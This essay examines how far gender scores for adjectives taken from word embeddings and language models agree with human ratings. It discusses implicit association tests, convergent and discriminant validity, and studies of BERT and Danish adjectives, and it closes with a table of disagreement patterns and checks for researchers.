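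In *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases*, Durrheim, Schuld and colleagues (2022) similarly argue that word embeddings can reveal subtle biases that people may not express explicitly.

The best evidence that word vectors reflect implicit attitudes more closely than explicit ones comes from the implicit association test (IAT), which infers associations from how quickly people sort words or pictures. If someone sorts faster when flowers share a response key with pleasant words than when insects do, the test counts this as an implicit preference for flowers over insects. *Predicting implicit attitudes with natural language data* (Bhatia and Walasek, 2023) used about 200,000 responses to 95 such tests, on topics such as dogs and cats or astrology and science. It estimated from word vectors how pleasant each topic was. These estimates explained 26% of the variation in implicit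 attitudes between topics, but no more than 13% of the variation in any of 11 explicit measures. The explicit measure they predicted best was participants' beliefs about their culture's attitudes, rather than participants' own preferences.

In *Echoes of Culture*, Charlesworth and Cunningham (2024) found a similar pattern across 55 topics and about 100,000 Americans. Associations in current English text were strongly related to people's implicit attitudes but not to their explicit ones. Text therefore seems closer to what people have picked up from their culture than to their considered opinions.

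Both studies measured whether people find things good or bad, so the results may not apply to the gender of adjectives. For their best estimates, Bhatia and Walasek also fitted the vectors to human ratings of how pleasant words are, so those estimates didn't come from text alone. The standard embedding test, which does not use those ratings, explained only 13% of the variation in implicit attitudes.

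The premise about writers is doubtful because they expect editors, employers and readers to see their words, even if they don't expect a researcher to measure them. Publishing an article is more public than filling in an anonymous questionnaire, so a journalist may have more reason than a rater to hide an unpopular view. The *People's Daily* during the Cultural Revolution is an extreme example.

Writers' associations may also differ from the public's, and readers of different publications may differ from each other. To address this, Lynott, Walsh and colleagues (2019), in *Are You What You Read?*, built an implicit test about immigration from the words that appeared near "immigrant" and "migrant" on the websites of two British newspapers, the *Daily Mail* and the *Guardian*, and gave it to readers of those papers. Most comparisons of gender scores don't match the raters to the text in this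 way.

Even an accurate writer may mention the unusual more often than the ordinary, as with "male nurse". Charlesworth and Cunningham also found that the strong correlations with present-day American attitudes persisted in English books from the past 200 years and in text in most of 53 other languages. A correlation alone therefore can't show that a text records the attitudes of its own time and place.

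Finally, a model's score depends on the analyst's choices, such as the choice of gender words, which made a large difference in Joseph and Morgan's comparison. Human ratings also depend on how the question is worded, but raters can explain how they understood it. If an analyst tries many settings and keeps the one that best matches human ratings, the ratings have become the standard, and the resulting score cannot be used to correct them.

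### The argument that both can be right

A third argument avoids choosing between the two:

1. The rating and the model score answer different questions.
2. Correct answers to different questions can differ.
3. Therefore, a disagreement does not by itself show that either is wrong.

The argument is valid, and its first premise is often true. People can rate "effeminate" as feminine even though writers apply it to men, and neither result is a mistake.

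Someone can defend any bad score by saying it measures "associations in language", even when it disagrees with the ratings because the training text was too small. Jiao and Luo's suggestion that raters are hypocritical carries a similar risk, since any rating closer to neutral than the model score could count as evidence of hypocrisy.

To avoid this, researchers should state in advance what the score measures and what result would count against it. Suppose someone claims that a score measures whom writers describe as "gentle", and the score leans female. A researcher could take 200 random sentences in which the word describes a woman or a man and count how many describe women. If women are 30% of all the people described in the text but only 20% of those described as gentle, writers use the word disproportionately for men. The difference is about three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely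 explanation. The score would then be wrong about what it is supposed to measure, regardless of the human ratings.

A claim about broader associations in the text needs other tests. The score should stay about the same when the researcher retrains the vectors or replaces "he" and "she" with other suitable gender words. It should also put obvious cases such as "pregnant" on the correct side and predict something about how people understand or use the adjectives. A score that fails all these tests is a bad measure, whether or not it was meant to match the ratings.

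### Convergent and discriminant validity

A score is valid if it measures what researchers say it measures. It has convergent validity if it correlates strongly with other measures of the same thing, and discriminant validity if it correlates less strongly with measures of different things. In 1959, Campbell and Fiske introduced a way to check both by measuring several traits with several methods and comparing all the correlations.

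The table applies their idea to gender and pleasantness, using invented correlations. Higher gender scores mean more female.

| Pair of measures | What they share | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gender rating and gender score from the model | Trait | 0.50 |
| Pleasantness rating and pleasantness score from the model | Trait | 0.70 |
| Gender rating and pleasantness rating | Method | 0.30 |
| Gender score and pleasantness score from the model | Method | 0.65 |
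| Gender rating and pleasantness score from the model | Neither | 0.35 |
| Pleasantness rating and gender score from the model | Neither | 0.55 |

The model's gender score has a correlation of 0.50 with people's gender ratings, but it correlates even more closely with their pleasantness ratings, so its discriminant validity is poor. The score does contain some information about gender, since its correlation with the gender ratings is still 0.42 after controlling for rated pleasantness. But if the score for "gentle" is more female than people's ratings, the reason may simply be that "gentle" is a pleasant word.

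The correlation of 0.65 also shows a method effect, meaning that two scores agree because researchers produced them in the same way. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found method effects in tests of language models by comparing how 56 tests ranked 53 models. The gender and race versions of the same bias test ranked the models more similarly than two different tests of gender bias did.

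Some of the tests also seemed to measure the wrong thing. Accuracy on BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, correlated more strongly with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The correct answer is that the question can't be answered. A model that chooses John may associate "strong" with men, or it may reason badly. Desai and colleagues compared rankings of models, not of adjectives, but two gender scores for adjectives could also agree only because they use the same sentence template.

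### Using behaviour as a third measure

When human ratings and text-based scores disagree, comparing them again cannot show which is better. Researchers need a third measure that depends on neither, such as how people react to the words.

*Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep* (Hauser and Schwarz, 2022) gives an example about pleasantness rather than gender. People rate the verb "cause" as neutral, at 5.1 on a scale from 1 (unpleasant) to 9 (pleasant), but in text it usually comes before unpleasant words such as "death", "problems" and "damage". Hauser and Schwarz found four such verbs, and four others, including "restore", that people rate as fairly neutral but that usually come before pleasant words. They also chose control verbs that had the same ratings but lacked these patterns.

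Participants saw a verb briefly and then judged whether another word was positive or negative. Verbs that tend to appear near negative words helped people recognise negative words, and verbs that tend to appear near positive words helped with positive ones. The control verbs had no such effect, so the ratings could not explain the difference. In this case, the words a verb appears with in text predicted people's automatic reactions better than the ratings did. People may still be right to call "cause" neutral when they consider its meaning.

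A similar experiment on gender would use adjectives that people rate as neutral but writers apply mostly to one sex, along with control adjectives with similar ratings.

### Response times from 802,070 people

Porshnev, Kiy and colleagues tested language models against the gender–career Implicit Association Test (IAT) in *Modelling Implicit Bias in Gender–Career Associations*. In the IAT, participants use two keys to sort male names, female names, career words and family words. In one part, male names share a key with career words, and female names with family words. In the other, the pairings are switched. On average, people respond faster when male names share a key with career words.

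The data came from 802,070 people in the United States and the United Kingdom between 2005 and 2021. Porshnev and colleagues compared the average response times with distances between the words in 25 language models, using 675 variants of the models and distance measures. The 12 large language models, from the Llama and Mistral families, had an average correlation of 0.459, compared with about 0.2 for each of the older types. The highest correlation, 0.659, came from a small Llama 2 model. The best older model, which used vectors trained on television subtitles, reached 0.597.

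These are absolute values, so they don't show whether each correlation was positive or negative. If a model shares people's associations, words that are farther apart in the model should take longer to sort together. Most of the older models showed this pattern, but the large language models consistently showed the opposite, as did GloVe. So a high figure does not mean that a large language model matched people in the expected way.

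Porshnev and colleagues found that distances in the large models strongly reflected whether the item was a personal name or a common noun. People also sort names faster than nouns. A model's distances could therefore correlate with response times just by separating names from nouns, as this invented example shows.

| Word to sort | Category sharing the key | Response time (ms) | Distance in the model |
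|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | career | 750 | 0.5 |
| Ben | family | 850 | 0.5 |
| salary | male | 900 | 0.8 |
| salary | female | 1000 | 0.8 |

The correlation between the last two columns is 0.83. People are 100 milliseconds slower when the pairing goes against the stereotype, but the distance in the model does not change. The model has no gender–career association, and its high correlation comes entirely from the difference between a name and a noun, which is a failure of discriminant validity. That failure does not explain the reversed sign in the real data, because Porshnev and colleagues report that names had shorter distances as well as faster responses, which should produce a positive correlation.

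A better test would subtract one response time from the other for each word and compare the result with the difference between the model's two distances. Speed differences between names and nouns would then cancel out.

The very large sample doesn't solve this problem. When Porshnev and colleagues split the participants into random halves, the models' results in the two halves correlated above 0.99. The results are therefore highly reliable, but a measure of the wrong thing can be just as reliable. The correlations also cover only the words in one test, however many people sorted them.

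Implicit tests are an imperfect standard. Researchers disagree about what the IAT measures, and people's scores can change considerably when they retake it. *Specificity and incremental predictive validity of implicit attitudes* notes that implicit and explicit attitudes are usually only modestly related to how people behave towards other groups. A model score that predicts sorting speed may still be only weakly related to how people treat each other.

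### Danish adjectives and readers' guesses

In *Gender Bias in Language Comprehension*, Hansen and Mengel-Niemann (2020) asked 157 people to rate 72 common Danish adjectives from −5 (very feminine) to +5 (very masculine). Another 150 people read sentences that each used three of these adjectives to describe "the person", "the figure", "the shadow" or "the silhouette", then chose whether the sentence was about a man or a woman. One sentence, in translation, was "The person was beautiful, sexual, and scared", and its adjectives had an average rating of −1.84.

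The ratings predicted the readers' choices well. Each additional point towards the masculine end multiplied the odds of choosing "man" by about five. If readers were evenly divided on one sentence, about 84% would choose "man" for a sentence rated one point more masculine. Since the raters and readers were different people, the result can't come from people keeping their choices consistent with their own ratings. This is good evidence that gender ratings capture something that affects how people interpret a description.

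This evidence is limited because readers had to choose a man or a woman, and they may not have pictured either until the question appeared. Hansen and Mengel-Niemann cite an earlier study in which people took longer to read sentences that referred to characters such as a firefighter as "she", which suggests that readers do form such expectations without being asked, but they did not measure reading times themselves. They also left out adjectives with mild leanings, which made the choices easier to predict. Most of the readers were pupils at one secondary school, and the study appeared in a student journal.

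Hansen and Mengel-Niemann did not test a language model, but their design could show whether ratings or model scores are better at predicting readers' choices. A researcher would choose adjectives on which the two disagree and fit the equation

$$\log\frac{P(\text{man})}{P(\text{woman})}=a+b\times\text{rating}+c\times\text{model score}$$

with both scores converted to the same units. If $b$ is large and $c$ is close to zero, the ratings predict the choices and the model score adds nothing. If $c$ is large and $b$ is close to zero, the reverse is true. If both are large, each contains information that the other lacks, which would support the argument that they measure different things.

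### Word choices and stated views

A model score that agrees with the average human rating may still agree with some groups of people much more than others. Watson, Beekhuizen and Stevenson examined this in *What social attitudes about gender does BERT encode?* (2023), using data from two earlier experiments that had recorded both people's language choices and their views on gender. Neither experiment used adjectives, but the method would work for them.

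Watson and colleagues asked 301 Americans to complete sentences such as "Sally is a ___ from Utah" with "firewoman", "fireman" or "firefighter", and to answer a questionnaire about the social roles of women and men. The researchers divided the participants into progressive, moderate and conservative groups of about 90 people each, based on their views of gender rather than their political party.

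BERT splits some of these words into several pieces, which makes their probabilities hard to compare directly. Watson and colleagues therefore estimated how well the rest of the sentence, $C$, fits each word, $V$, and multiplied this by the word's frequency:

$$P(V\mid C)=\frac{P(C\mid V)\,P(V)}{\sum_{V'}P(C\mid V')\,P(V')}$$

The table shows the average logarithm of the probability that BERT gave to the word each person chose. Numbers closer to zero mean a better match. A model that gave each of the three words a probability of one third would score −1.10, assuming natural logarithms.

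| Views on gender | Women's names | Men's names | All names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive | −1.43 | −1.01 | −1.23 |
| Moderate | −1.33 | −0.75 | −1.05 |
| Conservative | −1.40 | −0.78 | −1.08 |

Watson and colleagues conclude that BERT most resembles people with moderate to conservative views. It does match them better than it matches other groups, but the match is poor for every group. For women's names, BERT did worse in every group than guessing equally among the words would have, mainly because it favoured masculine words such as "fireman" far more than people did.

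BERT could resemble conservative participants partly because "fireman" is a common word. The formula includes each word's frequency, and the masculine words are the most common. Watson and colleagues also suggest that frequency may explain the poor results for women's names. People's word choices are not a pure measure of their views on gender either. In the original experiment, Republicans with progressive views on gender did not use more neutral words the way Democrats did.

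The other experiment gave a similar result. In it, 160 Americans rated how natural "they" sounded when it referred to various people, as in "My friend said they would be coming late to dinner". The correlation between BERT's predictions and the average ratings, ignoring the sign, was 0.59 for participants with low acceptance of nonbinary people, 0.60 for those with medium acceptance and 0.43 for those with high acceptance. The last group had only 24 people, so noisier averages may explain part of the gap.

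For adjectives, researchers could give raters the same kind of questionnaire and average the gender ratings separately for groups with different views. If a model score matched one group clearly better, its disagreement with the overall average would partly depend on whose views the model reflects. The groups should be the same size so that noise affects them equally.

### Judging the measure and judging the model

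A high correlation with human ratings can be evidence both that a measure works and that the model is biased. Joseph and Morgan make this point about word embeddings. The correlation supports researchers who study culture in using embeddings to measure what people believe, but it also shows those worried about bias that the embeddings contain many social stereotypes.

Whether a model's gender scores should match human ratings depends on their use. Suppose a novelist wants to describe a character without hinting at the character's gender, and uses a program to check the description for hints. The program should score "burly" as masculine because readers will associate the word with men, even if the novelist dislikes the stereotype. A program that rated every adjective as neutral would be useless here. The scores should match human ratings, preferably from people similar to the expected readers.

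When a model judges job applicants, matching human stereotypes is not the goal. Shrestha and colleagues note that organisations use masked language models to infer personal attributes from job applications and interviews, and warn that gender bias would make this risky. Removing names may not prevent the bias, because a model could infer an applicant's gender from words like "warm". Research cited by Hansen and Mengel-Niemann found that letters of recommendation for women contained more communal adjectives. If the model also associated leadership with men, it might give a woman a lower score.

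A hiring model's correlation with human ratings is not enough to determine whether its decisions are fair. A model with a low correlation could have biases that people do not share, and a model with a high correlation may contain a stereotype without using it in a particular decision. A more direct test is to change only the names and pronouns in an application and see whether the model's assessment changes. Swapping adjectives such as "warm" and "assertive" between otherwise identical applications would test whether the words put some applicants at a disadvantage.

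Desai and colleagues describe a fairness test in which a model uses details including race, gender and education to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. A model that reflects real income inequalities may predict larger differences between groups and so get a worse fairness score. Such a model would be useful for studying inequality but dangerous for deciding who gets a loan.

The table below lists common patterns of disagreement between human ratings and model scores, with their most likely causes. Other causes are possible, and several can occur together.

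| Pattern of disagreement | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The order of the adjectives matches, but nearly all of them lean male in the model | The model score has the wrong neutral point, perhaps because of generic "he" | See where adjectives that people rate as neutral fall, and try other gender words |
| A few words, such as "effeminate", are at opposite ends | Raters judged meaning, while the score reflects usage | Ask new raters about usage, and count whom the word describes in a sample of sentences |
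| Pleasant adjectives are too female in the model | The score partly measures pleasantness | Compare adjectives that are equally pleasant but differ in gender rating |
| The largest errors are for rare adjectives | The model had too few examples of them | Retrain the vectors several times and see which scores change |
| The score matches ratings of female adjectives but not of male ones | The male gender words work poorly, or the male adjectives often describe things | Replace the male gender words, and read sentences containing the worst-matched adjectives |
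| A chat model ranks adjectives correctly but rates nearly all of them close to neutral | Trained caution, or a general habit of moderate answers | Ask for pleasantness ratings and see whether they use more of the scale |
| People's direct answers are more neutral than the score, especially for insulting adjectives | Raters may be hiding their views | Ask about a few of these adjectives with the list method |
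| The score matches one group of raters much better than another | The training text may reflect that group's views or habits | Compare groups of equal size, and check whether word frequency explains the difference |
| Ratings and score still disagree after these checks | They may measure different things | Test which one predicts readers' choices for the disputed adjectives |
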